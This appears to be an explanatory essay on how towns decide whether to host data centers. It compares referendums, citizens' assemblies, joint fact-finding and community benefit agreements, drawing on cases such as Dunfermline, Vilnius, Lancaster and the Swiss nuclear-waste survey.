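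Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, adopted stricter zoning for data centers in October 2026, after a group of companies had submitted plans for one on nearly seven acres of industrial land. On November 12, the city's planning commission approved the plans 5–0 over residents' opposition. Its chairman said the commission had to apply the old ordinance. Pennsylvania generally judges a development plan by the rules in force when the developer filed it, so the companies did not need to show that they had already spent money on the project.

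The unanimous vote is therefore poor evidence that the commissioners liked the project, let alone that Bethlehem's residents did. Boyle Construction, one of the developers, said it was trying to meet as many of the new requirements as possible. Its voluntary compliance may spare the neighbors some noise, but they cannot enforce it.

### The case for a vote

A public vote gives every voter an equal say, while hearings favor people who have free evenings and speak well, and private negotiations favor whoever has the better advisers. A vote also gives a clear answer. If 80% of the electorate opposes a project, officials can't dismiss the opposition as a loud minority, as they can with an angry crowd at a hearing.

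Votes also make secret deals harder. In Harwood, the mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with Applied Digital in July 2025. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the amendment, says residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September (Rogelberg 2026, *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'*). The company says it holds town halls and other meetings well beyond what the law requires. If a project needed voters' approval, the developer would have to explain it to the public before building, even if officials had signed nondisclosure agreements.

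The legal scholar Stephen Holmes argues in *The AI curse* that AI could make the wealthy less dependent on ordinary people's work and taxes, and that local permission is one of the last things citizens can withhold. On this view, a voter-approval rule is better than a ban because a company will offer a town a lot in exchange for approval but has no reason to bargain with a town whose charter forbids data centers.

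### Objections and replies

A ballot usually offers only two choices. Suppose 40 of 100 voters want no data center on any terms, 35 would accept one with a strict noise limit, and 25 would accept the developer's plan as it stands. The plan loses 75 to 25, although 60 people would have accepted a quieter version. A permanent ban might pass by the same margin if the 35 in the middle don't trust the council to insist on the noise limit. The people who write the question therefore have a lot of influence over the result.

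Better drafting can solve part of this problem. Grove City's measure set standards for a project's effects on the community, and one in Perry, Ohio, requires financial guarantees from developers who seek certain tax breaks. But few measures were tailored this closely to their communities. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, adopted the same 25 MW limit as Trenton, and a proposed statewide amendment used that limit too. Voters can only accept or reject the text on the ballot, whereas a council or a citizens' assembly can revise a proposal as it learns more.

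Critics also doubt that voters know enough. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports that few Americans say they know a lot about data centers, and Kennedy's *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) found many people unsure about them or unfamiliar with them. Some campaigns are also one-sided. The Monterey Park ban had no formal opposition because the developer had withdrawn in March and stayed out of the campaign. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, complained afterward that the result was a sign to businesses that the area was closed to them.

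Voters can do reasonably well without detailed knowledge, however. The political scientist Arthur Lupia studied five competing insurance measures on California's 1988 ballot and found that poorly informed voters who knew which side the insurance industry was on voted much like well-informed ones. This shortcut is less reliable for data centers, because a homeowner may rightly suspect that a developer's interests differ from her own and still not know whether the project would raise her electricity bill or lower her property tax. But voters should be compared with the officials who would otherwise decide, and the Box Elder commissioners voted without being sure whether they could refuse.

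A town vote also leaves out people beyond the town line. Trenton's main opposition group is called Woodsdale and Trenton Environmental Resistance, but Woodsdale is an unincorporated community outside the city, so its residents could not vote on the city's charter. Neither could construction workers in the next town who wanted the jobs. A council election excludes them too, so this is an objection to local control in general more than to referendums. But a council can hear outsiders and change a project to suit them, whereas once a measure is on the ballot, outsiders can only try to persuade voters.

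The most serious practical problem with local votes is that they often come too late. Many residents organize only after they learn of a project, and by then the developer may have a vested right. Officials are often partly to blame, as in Trenton, where the council's reading of the charter sent the petition to court. A standing rule like Grove City's avoids this problem by requiring the vote before the permit, when a developer has little to lose except its plans. But a developer can avoid the vote by proposing 19 MW on 49 acres, or by going to a town that doesn't hold one.

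## Deciding by citizens' assemblies and other deliberation

Voters can reject a data center because its noise limit is too weak, but they cannot strengthen the limit by voting. They also don't have to explain their votes to the neighbors who will live with the result. This second problem matters most to theorists of deliberative democracy, who hold that a decision gains authority over the people it binds when those people have first been well informed and discussed their reasons with each other.

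### Why exchanging reasons might matter

The philosopher Joshua Cohen argued in "Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy" (1989) that democratic decisions are legitimate if they could result from free and reasoned agreement among equals. He accepted that a real discussion might have to end in a vote, but he said people must first defend their positions with reasons that others could accept. Jürgen Habermas proposed a similar test in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), under which a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could accept it in a rational discussion.

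Suppose a man who lives ten miles from a proposed data center supports it because it would lower his property tax. He can vote for it without explaining why. But if he has to justify it to a woman whose house would be next to the chillers, his lower tax is a poor reason for her to lose sleep to the noise. He may have to argue instead that the county needs the money for its school and can afford to build her a sound wall. She may still disagree, but he will have answered her objection, and she may get the wall.

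Discussion can also turn up options that were not on the ballot, such as the quieter data center that 60 of the 100 voters in the earlier example would have accepted.

Critics doubt that real discussions work this way. Lynn Sanders argued in "Against Deliberation" (1997) that discussions favor people who already have status and know how to sound reasonable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein collected evidence that like-minded people tend to become more extreme in their views after discussing an issue. A meeting that opponents of a data center organize for each other could easily have both problems. Citizens' assemblies use lotteries and facilitators to reduce these problems.

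### How an assembly works

In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lottery hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The Scottish city of Dunfermline held one over three weekends in January and February 2026. According to the *Dunfermline New City Assembly Final Evaluation Report* (Vives and Goni, 2026), the organizers mailed invitations to 9,000 addresses and recruited 35 people, of whom 31 took part. Organizers usually draw the final group from those who reply, so that it matches the population on traits such as age, gender and education. Poorer people tend to reply less often, so Dunfermline sent a fifth of its letters to the most deprived areas. It paid each member £500.

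The Dunfermline members then heard from policy experts, local charities and youth groups. An assembly on a data center might hear from the developer, a utility engineer, a hydrologist and someone who lives beside a similar facility. The Dunfermline members discussed the evidence at five tables, each with a facilitator whose job was to bring in quiet people and keep others from dominating. On the last weekend they drafted recommendations, revised them over several rounds and voted on priorities. Officials are supposed to respond to an assembly's recommendations. Dunfermline's members were to meet a council committee in March and hold a reunion a year later.

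Matching the population does not guarantee seats for the people with the most at stake. In the hypothetical county where 300 of 40,300 residents live close to a 250 MW campus, a 40-member assembly drawn purely at random would have a 74% chance of including none of those neighbors. Organizers could reserve seats for them, but deciding how many would reopen the dispute over how much say each group deserves. At the least, the neighbors should be among the speakers.

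### Compared with a public hearing

Speakers at a public hearing select themselves. Each typically gets a few minutes, and officials seldom have to answer. Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick studied the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in Massachusetts and found that speakers were older than other voters and more likely to be male and to own their homes. Most opposed the housing under discussion. Officials can learn from such a hearing how strongly some people feel, but very little about what the town as a whole thinks.

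Hearings also tend to come late. Hermantown's residents got theirs only after the city had been discussing the data center for more than a year. Verhulst and Chwalisz make both complaints about hearings and recommend assemblies for data centers instead. Chwalisz runs DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes assemblies. Verhulst and Chwalisz's main example is a New York project in which residents deliberated about the reuse of data during the Covid pandemic. The project is decent evidence that ordinary people can handle a technical subject, but the residents did not have to decide whether to live beside a power plant.

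One clear advantage of hearings is that anyone can speak. Neighbors who aren't chosen in the lottery have no seat in the assembly, so a town that convenes an assembly should still hold hearings.

### What changed in Dunfermline and Vilnius

Evaluators have studied Dunfermline's assembly and another in Vilnius, Lithuania, in some detail, though neither dealt with a data center. Dunfermline's members discussed the future of their city, and the Vilnius assembly considered how to get residents to walk, cycle and use public transport more.

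In Dunfermline, 27 members answered the same questions before and after the assembly. On a six-point scale, their average rating of their own understanding of the local economy rose from 3.74 to 4.63, and their trust in councillors rose from 3.41 to 3.85. Vives and Goni caution that, without a comparison group, they cannot say the assembly caused the changes. The gains in knowledge are statistically solid, but members rated themselves and nobody tested them. The gain in trust is barely significant by the usual statistical test, and is no longer significant after correcting for the six outcomes the evaluators tested.

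Almost no participants in Dunfermline felt pressured to agree to a recommendation. But some facilitators joined in the arguments they were supposed to moderate, and one invited outside observers to review a group's draft. The review changed the draft's substance. Such a review would be a serious lapse in an assembly on a data center, where the observers might include the developer.

The Vilnius assembly met between September and December 2025. *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Vilnius Citizens' Assembly* (Bortkevičiūtė and Petronytė-Urbonavičienė, 2026) reports that 57% of members said they had changed their views on the issues. In interviews, though, members more often said they had learned a lot than that they had changed their minds, and many had favored greener transport from the start.

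The lottery selected 54 people, but only 43 agreed to take part, and about 30 came to a typical session. Young people were underrepresented, and people who mainly drive had less of a voice in the discussions, which matters because the assembly was about reducing car use. The organizers had balanced the group by usual mode of transport, among other traits, but the members were still unusually active citizens. The share who had done volunteer work was 31 percentage points higher than among Lithuanians generally.

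It is hard to tell how much either assembly changed policy. Vilnius gave its assembly's 24 recommendations to a working group of city staff and published a first progress report in April 2026. But some of the recommendations closely match goals already in the city's development plan, and some participants and observers thought the city had used the assembly mainly to legitimize decisions it was already considering.

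In Dunfermline, shortly before the assembly's final weekend, the council's governing party proposed spending £5 million on the city, partly on existing priorities and partly on whatever the assembly recommended. The organizers told members about the proposal but warned them that the council had not yet approved it. People who speak at hearings are rarely offered funding for their recommendations. Even so, a council can much more easily fund improvements that residents suggest than turn away a billion-dollar investor because residents object.

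Both evaluations openly report failures, but their sponsors had an interest in the result. The Electoral Reform Society commissioned the evaluation of the Dunfermline assembly, which it had helped run. The city of Vilnius and DemocracyNext commissioned the other.

### South Korea's Climate Citizens' Assembly

South Korea opened a national Climate Citizens' Assembly on May 16, 2026, with 200 members, 20 of whom also help with planning. Korea Climate Assembly Wiki's *AI and Data Centers*, part of a private archive that one of the assembly's moderators keeps, lists data centers among the proposed topics. The agenda was still open in early June, when the government invited the public to suggest topics (Lee, 2026, *Presidential climate body opens public agenda submissions for Citizens' Climate Assembly*).

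About 70% of South Korea's data centers are in the Seoul region, where the grid is short of capacity. One proposed question was whether to cap that share and steer new data centers toward Honam in the southwest and Gangwon in the northeast. Others were whether new data centers must run entirely on renewable power from the day they open, and whether to pause permits while the government writes a standard, as Singapore did between 2019 and 2022. Korea Climate Assembly Wiki's *Renewable Allocation* covers the related question of whether data centers, electric cars, exporters or households should get scarce renewable power first.

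A national assembly can sensibly consider how a country shares out its electricity, but it is less suited to speaking for the places that would host the data centers. If the 200 members matched the population, about 100 would come from the Seoul region and about 25 from Honam and Gangwon combined. Discussion might make the Seoul members more considerate, but they could still choose to put noisy data centers in other regions, as a majority of voters could, so Honam's towns would need their own say.

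The assembly's recommendations are advisory. Herald Business describes a draft decree under which a national climate committee would deliberate on the assembly's proposals and adopt them. Government agencies would have three months to report how they had acted on the proposals. The decree would also give young people more seats than their share of the population, because they will live longest with climate change. By the same logic, a local assembly could give extra seats to a data center's neighbors.

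Requiring officials to report back makes it harder for them to quietly ignore a recommendation, but someone has to check the reports. About half of Dunfermline's members wanted a continuing role in monitoring their council. Monitoring is easier for the Korean assembly because it is permanent. Korea Climate Assembly Wiki's *Implementation Monitoring* (2026) raises the possibility of a monitoring body that could send an ignored recommendation back to the next group of members.

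### Who writes the question

Even fair, well-informed deliberation can miss the option most people want if the officials who convene it leave that option out. Oregon's data center advisory committee is a useful test case, although Governor Tina Kotek appointed its seven members rather than drawing them by lottery. Newsberg reported in August 2026 that the committee would not recommend a statewide moratorium. "That was not our charge," said its co-chair, Margaret Hoffmann. Kotek had asked how Oregon should pursue data center development while looking after its natural resources. A DHM Research poll found that two-thirds of Oregon voters supported a pause on new AI data centers.

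So the charge kept the committee from considering a popular option, but the choice of members also affected what the committee did. They included energy-industry veterans, people with ties to conservation groups and a county commissioner who favors data centers. At their August meeting, members dismissed water use as a non-issue, arguing that many data centers recycle their water and use less than a large farm. Yet Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, consume nearly 40% of that city's water, and nothing in the charge stopped the committee from looking into that. Members also wanted companies and local governments to disclose far more about tax breaks, water and energy, so the committee did not simply side with the industry.

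A narrow mandate can be fair, since a committee can't study everything in a few months and Oregon's legislature can still debate a moratorium. But it would be unfair if officials later cited the committee's report as evidence that Oregon had considered and rejected a moratorium.

Organizers can also steer a discussion without removing any option. According to the Korean moderator's notes, citizens should not lean toward optimism or pessimism about AI, but the lesson of the exercise is that governance, not technology, determines the effect on the climate. That may well be true, but a member who thinks the country should have fewer data centers under any rules would have to argue against the moderator.

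In *Fit for What Purpose?*, Kassir (2026) argues that a data center project should be judged by how well it fits what a community is already trying to achieve, and that it is pointless to ask whether data centers are good or bad in the abstract. An assembly could therefore consider whether a specific project should go ahead and, if so, on what terms. If officials ask only about the terms, they are assuming that it will go ahead.

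Members can also help set the question. In Dunfermline, they voted on which themes to discuss. In Vilnius, the question grew broader during the process, which left less time for drafting, and 47% of members thought the drafting time was too short. As a result, some recommendations were vague.

In 2017, South Korea's government halted work on two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and let a citizens' panel decide whether to finish them. The method resembled a deliberative poll, in which organizers survey a random sample before and after discussion instead of asking it to write recommendations. In the first survey, 36.6% favored finishing the reactors and 35.8% were undecided. After about a month of study and a three-day meeting, 59.5% of the 471 members chose to finish them. The government had chosen the question, but the result went against President Moon Jae-in, who had campaigned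 on canceling the reactors. He accepted the decision.

### Lafont's objection

Even when the question is open, an assembly leaves out almost everyone. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving an assembly the power to decide would require everyone else to defer to it blindly. Suppose 40 residents study a data center for three months and come to support it, but their neighbors, who haven't heard the same evidence, still oppose it. If the council follows the assembly, it puts what residents might have thought after studying the matter above what they actually think. This resembles Dworkin's objection to hypothetical consent.

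Lafont doesn't think it helps much that an assembly's members resemble the population. Assemblies often split, and outsiders cannot tell whether the majority or the minority shares their values. They also can't vote the members out. Lafont wants assemblies to inform public debate and challenge officials, not to decide in the public's place.

The Vilnius evaluation gives her some support. By the end, only 24% of the city's residents had heard of citizens' assemblies as a way to take part in decisions. Among the members themselves, support for letting an assembly decide issues of national importance fell from 66% to 44%, and support for letting one decide local issues fell from 61% to 56%. The group was so small that the first drop is about seven people and the second is one or two, so only the first is worth much attention.

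One reply is that people already defer to juries, engineers and councillors whose reasoning they have never checked. Mark Warren and John Gastil argued in 2015 that people need good grounds for trust rather than expertise of their own, and that assemblies can provide those grounds. Assembly members have no donors to please or seats to defend. Residents of Box Elder County had to rely on three hurried commissioners, and might reasonably have preferred 40 neighbors who had studied the project. This is a good reason to listen to an assembly, but a weaker reason to let it make the final decision.

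In *Open Democracy* (2020), Hélène Landemore defends lotteries as a form of democratic representation because everyone has an equal chance to serve. A South Korean has a negligible chance of getting one of 200 seats. But a 30-member panel in Harwood, North Dakota, would include about one resident in 31, and nearly everyone in town would know a member and could ask them the reasons for the panel's decision. Lafont's objection is therefore much weaker in a small host community than in a country.

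The best reply is to let the public vote after the assembly has finished. In 2004 an assembly in British Columbia designed a new voting system for the province, which then held a referendum. About 58% of voters supported the proposal, but it failed because the government required 60%. Oregon took a more modest approach. In 2010, panels of randomly selected voters began studying some ballot measures and writing a page of findings for the official voters' pamphlet. Nobody has to defer blindly under either arrangement. A town could have an assembly negotiate the terms for a data center and then let residents accept or reject them. Negotiating the terms first would also address the problem that a ballot offers only two choices.

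The drawback is that this method takes time. Dunfermline took about eight months from the first design meetings to the final weekend, and a referendum would add more. A developer may not wait that long, and one that has already filed an application may acquire a vested right in the meantime. A town that wants to use this method should start before a developer appears or, where state law allows, impose a moratorium first.

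### Joint fact-finding

An assembly needs good evidence to deliberate well, but in a dispute over a data center each side often brings its own experts. Lawrence Susskind, a planning scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long promoted a method called joint fact-finding, in which the opposing sides commission a study together. A neutral mediator helps them agree on the questions, the experts and the methods before anyone collects data. The experts then show both sides a draft, answer their questions and state in the final report what remains uncertain.

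A joint study could have helped in the dispute over xAI's turbines in Memphis, where one side could cite the city's air samples and the other the satellite data. xAI, the health department and neighborhood groups would have had to agree beforehand on which pollutants to measure, where and for how long. They could also have agreed on how to respond to the results, for example that xAI would install better controls if pollution passed a certain level.

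In *Data Centers & Communities*, Hsu and Susskind (2026) recommend collaborative planning for data centers and suggest that it may prevent delays and lawsuits. They count more than 2,700 new data center projects planned or under construction in the United States. Developers have good reason to try this approach when they expect a lawsuit, but not when they expect quick approval. Officials may therefore need to require a joint study as a condition of rezoning and require the developer to disclose its figures on water, power and generators.

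The participants in a joint study usually represent organized groups, so residents who belong to none can be left out. One solution is to give the study to a citizens' assembly as evidence. The study might establish that the data center's fans will reach 50 decibels at the nearest bedroom window, but the assembly would still have to decide whether the county should accept that noise in exchange for a new school, and what the county owes the person who sleeps in that room.

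## Paying communities to accept data centers

The county could compensate a neighbor who loses sleep because of the data center, or it could build a school and give that neighbor nothing. Economists have two tests for whether a project is an improvement, and only one requires that the neighbor end up no worse off.

### Whether the winners actually pay

A project is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Cost-benefit analysis uses the Kaldor-Hicks test.

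In its own county, the hypothetical 250 MW campus costs its 300 neighbors $1.5 million a year ($5,000 each) and brings the other 40,000 residents $25 million a year ($625 each). The campus is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement because the gains exceed the losses by $23.5 million. It is not a Pareto improvement unless each neighbor receives at least $5,000 a year. Paying them that amount would cost each of the other residents $37.50 a year and leave them $587.50 ahead.

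Counting more people can change the result. If the campus raises household bills across the grid by a total of $50 million a year, it fails both tests.

Kaldor wrote in 1939 that whether to compensate the losers is a political question on which economists have no special authority. But compensation matters a great deal for consent, because if the county could have paid a neighbor but didn't, she had no offer to accept or refuse. The Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, therefore has the same weakness as hypothetical consent.

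Paying residents does not by itself mean they have consented. Suppose one neighbor sleeps during the day because she works nights, and the data center's noise is as bad for her as losing $20,000 a year. A payment of $5,000 a year leaves her $15,000 worse off, and officials will learn this only if they ask what she would accept. But if every neighbor can name a price and veto the project, some will exaggerate their losses. Governments therefore tend to set compensation by formula, which gives some people too little.

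### The Swiss nuclear waste survey

Offering people money to accept a burden can make them less willing to accept it, contrary to what economists usually expect. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found this in 1993 when they interviewed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for a nuclear waste repository. They published the results in "The Cost of Price Incentives" (1997).

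Interviewers asked residents whether they would accept the repository in their community, and 50.8% said yes. They then repeated the question, adding that parliament had decided to compensate everyone who lived there. The amount offered varied by resident, from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year, which was large compared with the local median household income of about $4,600 a month. Support fell to 24.6%, and the size of the offer made no significant difference. In a second survey of 206 people, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

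Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explained the drop as crowding-out, in which payment weakens a person's existing moral reasons for doing something. Switzerland had to put its nuclear waste somewhere, so many residents may have seen hosting it as a civic duty. Once money was involved, they could think of hosting as a sale, which many did not want to make.

One rival explanation is that residents were bargaining. The economists tested this by raising the offer for those who had refused it, and only one person then accepted. Another is that a generous offer makes a facility seem more dangerous. Few residents said they saw that link, although people don't always know what changed their minds.

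In *The Price of a Price*, Janssen and Mendys-Kamphorst (2004) offer a different explanation, based on social approval. In their model, altruists and egoists both want others to think well of them. Accepting a burden without payment earns approval because it looks generous. Payment reduces that approval, so fewer people may volunteer. The model also implies that withdrawing the payment does not restore the old norm and may make matters worse. If so, a developer whose cash offer reduces local support cannot restore that support just by withdrawing the offer.

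The survey's design is also a weakness, because the same people answered both questions in a row and some may have taken the second as a test of whether money could buy them. Their answers were also a poor guide to how the village would vote. Wolfenschiessen approved the repository in 1994 with annual payments on offer, though the canton's voters later blocked it.

Later research supports crowding-out in general more strongly than it supports the Swiss result. Bolle cites a review of 128 studies that found strong evidence of the effect, but those studies mostly tested rewards for individual tasks, not payments for living near a hazard. In a 2001 survey of Americans, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Howard Kunreuther found that benefits persuaded more people to accept a prison or a landfill than a nuclear waste repository.

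A data center is probably more like the landfill. Few people feel a civic duty to host a building for Google or xAI, so payment crowds out less goodwill.

### Which terms raise support for data centers

The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, surveyed more than 3,200 American adults. It asked the 2,642 who did not support a data center in their area what one-time tax rebate for every resident would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% said it would take more than $1 million. If people meant what they said, an offer of $10,000 would bring total support to nearly 60%. The rebates would cost $240 million in a county of median size, or almost ten years of the tax revenue in the example above.

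An actual offer of that size did not work as well. Myle reports in *Pennsylvania Residents Still Standing Their Ground, Saying No to $10,000* that offering $10,000 per household failed to win residents' trust in Project Hazelnut, a proposed data center in Pennsylvania. One case is weak evidence, but people who name a price in a survey have not yet had to consider a specific developer or site.

Terms that limit harm may raise support more than money does. thinc.blog's *Put Data Centers to Work* (2026) describes a survey by the Centre for Net Zero, the research arm of the energy company Octopus. Only 22% of the public supported connecting data centers on standard terms, which pass the cost of grid upgrades on to bills. Support was 43% if data centers had to lose power before any home did. It was highest if developers paid for batteries for nearby homes and businesses in exchange for a faster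 connection. Octopus has an interest in the subject because it sells energy services. But the result fits research that Kassir cites, in which news of lower property taxes did little to raise support until researchers paired it with evidence that electricity rates had not risen.

Some objections to data centers have little to do with the terms a community is offered. Heering and Voeten (2025), in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, ran an experiment in Germany on proposed data centers with varying features. Respondents strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this preference had a large effect even compared with a substantial rise in electricity prices. The Virginia institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which people seemed to judge landfills, warehouses and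 nuclear plants on their own merits, but data centers by their opinion of the AI industry. A developer can pay for a sound wall, but it is hard to see what payment would address an objection to the industry itself.

Polls that test messages are less reliable because they measure how people react to a favorable statement when nobody is arguing the other side. The Rainey Center, an advocacy group, told voters about benefits such as infrastructure upgrades, community funds and local jobs. The share who said this made them more supportive was 28 points higher than the share who said it made them less supportive.

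### Community benefit agreements

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises a host community money, services or limits on harm. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* explains that a local government, residents' groups or both may sign for the community. In return, the signers agree to support the project or at least not to oppose it, for example by not suing. Some states, including Texas, limit how local governments can use these contracts.

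Communities are now being offered large sums to accept data centers. Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Announces $110 Million Community Benefit Agreement* (2026) reports on a Maryland deal that also requires sustainability measures from the developer, Catellus. In Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania, two supervisors approved a 16-building complex that came with $14 million, according to WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026). Middlesex Township's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2026) earmarks the money for land preservation, public safety, parks and tax relief. More offers are likely, since the Associated Press' *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (2026) found that technology companies are also promising to take fewer tax breaks and be less secretive.

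Even a large payment may not reach the people who bear the harm. In November 2026, the borough council of Olyphant, Pennsylvania, voted 5–2 to settle with a data center developer and accept a $101 million agreement, despite pleas from residents. Bolus (2026), in *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents*, reports that the deal left out the local school district.

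Unlike a press release, a community benefits agreement is a contract, so the other party can sue if the developer breaks a binding promise. But a small town may struggle to pay for a lawsuit against a technology company, and a neighbor who is not a party to the contract may have no right to sue at all. *What a data center developer's community benefits agreement could mean* (Howell, 2026) found people in central Illinois divided over whether such agreements build trust or are empty promises. Whether an agreement is an empty promise depends largely on its wording.

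### What Lancaster has received

Lancaster, Pennsylvania, signed one of the earliest agreements for data centers, a twenty-year deal with Chirisa Technology Parks and its partners, who are building on two 75-acre campuses. The Federation of American Scientists searched for similar agreements and found no other that was both fully executed and publicly posted.

| Subject | What the developers promised | Weakness |
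|---|---|---|
| Noise | No louder than existing background noise at nearby homes and parks | No fixed decibel limit |
| Electricity | 100% clean energy | Buying renewable energy credits counts |
| Water | At most 20,000 gallons a day per campus | No efficiency standard for the cooling system |
| Jobs | A local hiring plan with percentage goals | No minimum number of local workers |
| Money | $10 million for each of two city funds | No direct community representative on the committee that guides one fund |

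The water cap is the best of these promises because anyone with a meter reading can check it. The site's previous user consumed 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. The noise clause also matters because the data centers will run all night, when the nearby highway has less traffic, as LancasterOnline reported. But it depends on a background noise measurement that both sides must trust.

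The developers can fall short of the promised 100% clean energy. WHP 580's *Lancaster Council Votes on Data Center Agreement* (2025) reports that the data centers must use at least 60% clean energy to operate, but that above this minimum the developers can pay a penalty instead of reaching 100%. Columbia Law School adds that the penalties come out of a $10 million letter of credit and that the developers have no further liability.

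The city has already done much of what it agreed to do. Under the agreement, the projects needed no further zoning hearings as long as the developers filed plans within two years. When the council tightened its zoning rules in July 2026, it let both projects continue, according to *Lancaster City Council votes to pass amendment to regulate data centers* (Mahfuz, 2026). Keystone Newsroom reported that construction had begun on the first site while an opponent's appeal was still pending.

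The developers had to pay $250,000 when the council approved the deal, but most of what they owe comes later. For each building, they owe each fund $2.5 million when they secure construction financing and another installment within 30 days of opening. The limits on noise, water and energy apply only once a building is running. The city's public summary lists these due dates but has no record of payments, so residents cannot use it to check whether any money has arrived. The developers did not respond when LancasterOnline asked for details of their noise study.

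This sequence favors the developers. Kassir notes that a community loses most of its leverage once a project has its approvals. Lancaster kept some because a court can order a data center to stop operating if it breaks the agreement. But a city that depends on the tax revenue may hesitate to ask for a shutdown.

Lancaster's residents had little part in the agreement. The group Lancaster Stands Up said it received a version only two days before the council voted. The contract is therefore evidence that the city's officials consented, but much weaker evidence that residents did.

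In The Dalles, Oregon, data center developers agreed to pay for upgrades to the water system. Officials said that revenue from data centers helped hold a 2025 increase in water rates to 7% instead of 35%, according to Issues in Science and Technology (2026). But the city redacted the water quantities in the agreements as trade secrets, so residents can't tell how much water they gave up in return.

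### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge and the Local Control Protection Act

A contract with one town does little for households elsewhere on the grid. The White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge is meant to protect them. Technology companies that signed it promised to invest in new power plants, support grid upgrades and negotiate with utilities so that residents would not pay for the companies' electricity needs. TechSpot points out that the pledge is not legally binding. According to *WATCH LIVE* (Rowe, 2026), President Trump was expected in July 2026 to announce that 23 governors had also signed.

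If companies fully kept the pledge, data centers would come closer to passing the Pareto test for electricity bills, but the pledge would not help people who live beside the fans. In a Rainey Center test, a message about the pledge produced a net shift of 22 points toward support for data centers, less than the message about community benefits did.

In *The data-center backlash has broken into the midterms*, Drapeau (2026) argues that the promise needs binding contracts with utilities, citing the utility AEP Ohio as an example. Developers there first asked for more than 30,000 MW, nearly three times the system's peak demand. New rules then required them to commit more money at each stage. Requests fell to about 13,000 MW when developers had to pay for a study, and they eventually signed contracts for 5,642 MW. Without those rules, other customers might have paid for power lines to data centers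 that nobody was going to build.

The Local Control Protection Act would use federal law to help communities bargain with data center developers. Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced it on June 11, 2026. According to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash*, the bill would restrict companies' ability to sue towns that reject data centers. Developers would also have to file a binding community benefit agreement or lose federal tax incentives. U.S. Congress' *Local Control Protection Act* (2026) went to the House committees on taxes and the judiciary and will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

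Restricting developers' lawsuits against towns might help towns more than requiring agreements would. A council that expects an expensive lawsuit if it refuses a project has little bargaining power and may accept whatever the developer offers. Requiring an agreement could still leave towns with little money unless the law also set a minimum payment.

### When payment becomes a bribe

Payments to residents for living near a data center are not bribes in the ordinary sense, though opponents often call them that. A bribe pays someone who decides on other people's behalf to serve the briber instead, as when a county commissioner takes $10,000 for a yes vote. A resident who accepts $10,000 a year to live with noise is giving up something of her own.

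Payments to a town's budget are harder to classify. No official pockets the money, but the council that approves the project also gets to spend it, and may care more about a new park than about 300 people who can't sleep. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that anti-bribery laws leave local governments little room to trade approval openly for benefits. Officials can still make binding agreements for benefits connected to a project's potential harms, such as paying for the emergency services a data center may need. Since 1994, the US Supreme Court has also held that what a government demands for a permit must relate to the project's effects and be roughly proportional to them.

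By that standard, a sound wall is clearly compensation. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026), whose full title also mentions a lazy river, describes some offers that are much harder to connect to any harm. A town might still reasonably prefer a swimming pool to quieter fans. But if residents make that choice, they should see the offer before the vote, and the people nearest the fans should get more than a share of the pool. The developer should also pay people who voted no, because paying only its supporters would be buying votes.

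In Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Visit*, a rich woman offers a bankrupt town a fortune if it will kill a man who once wronged her. The townspeople refuse indignantly, then start buying things on credit. Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Reiner Eichenberger used the story in a 1996 paper on siting unwanted facilities. The play also raises a separate worry about how freely a town can refuse a data center when it badly needs the money.

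### Whether a poor town's yes is free

In the Virginia survey, the median price of support was $10,000 among people with household incomes under $75,000 and $50,000 among those with incomes above $150,000. If a developer could build the same noisy campus beside 1,000 people in either a poor town or a rich one, compensation at those prices would cost $10 million in the poor town and $50 million in the rich one. The developer would therefore choose the poor town, which is also the better site under the Kaldor-Hicks test. But poorer people ask for less because $10,000 matters more to them, not because noise bothers them less.

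In 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo that applied this reasoning to toxic waste and called the logic of dumping it in the poorest countries "impeccable". He later said the memo was ironic. Many readers took the memo as a good reason to distrust the test.

Forbidding payment would not help a poor town, which might get the data center anyway, without the money, or lose an offer its residents wanted. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can be voluntary and benefit both sides but still be unfair, because one side takes too much of the gain. On this view, a poor town can validly consent to an unfair deal, and the remedy is to pay it more.

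Consent is more doubtful when the payment provides something residents should already have had. If a state has let a town's water system fail and a developer offers to fix it, residents who refuse the data center go without clean water. The developer didn't cause the failure, but the officials who did should not cite the town's agreement as proof that residents welcomed the project.

*Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that Jay, Maine, had trouble finding another use for its closed paper mill. Although its options were poor, the town made a reasonably free choice, because it spent two years on the project and nobody seems to have threatened it with something worse if it refused. A town in the same position with three weeks to decide and no lawyer would be much more likely to accept too little. Kassir warns that such a town may see its first big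 proposal as too important to lose, and may judge it by a one-time payment that is small compared with decades of possible tax revenue.

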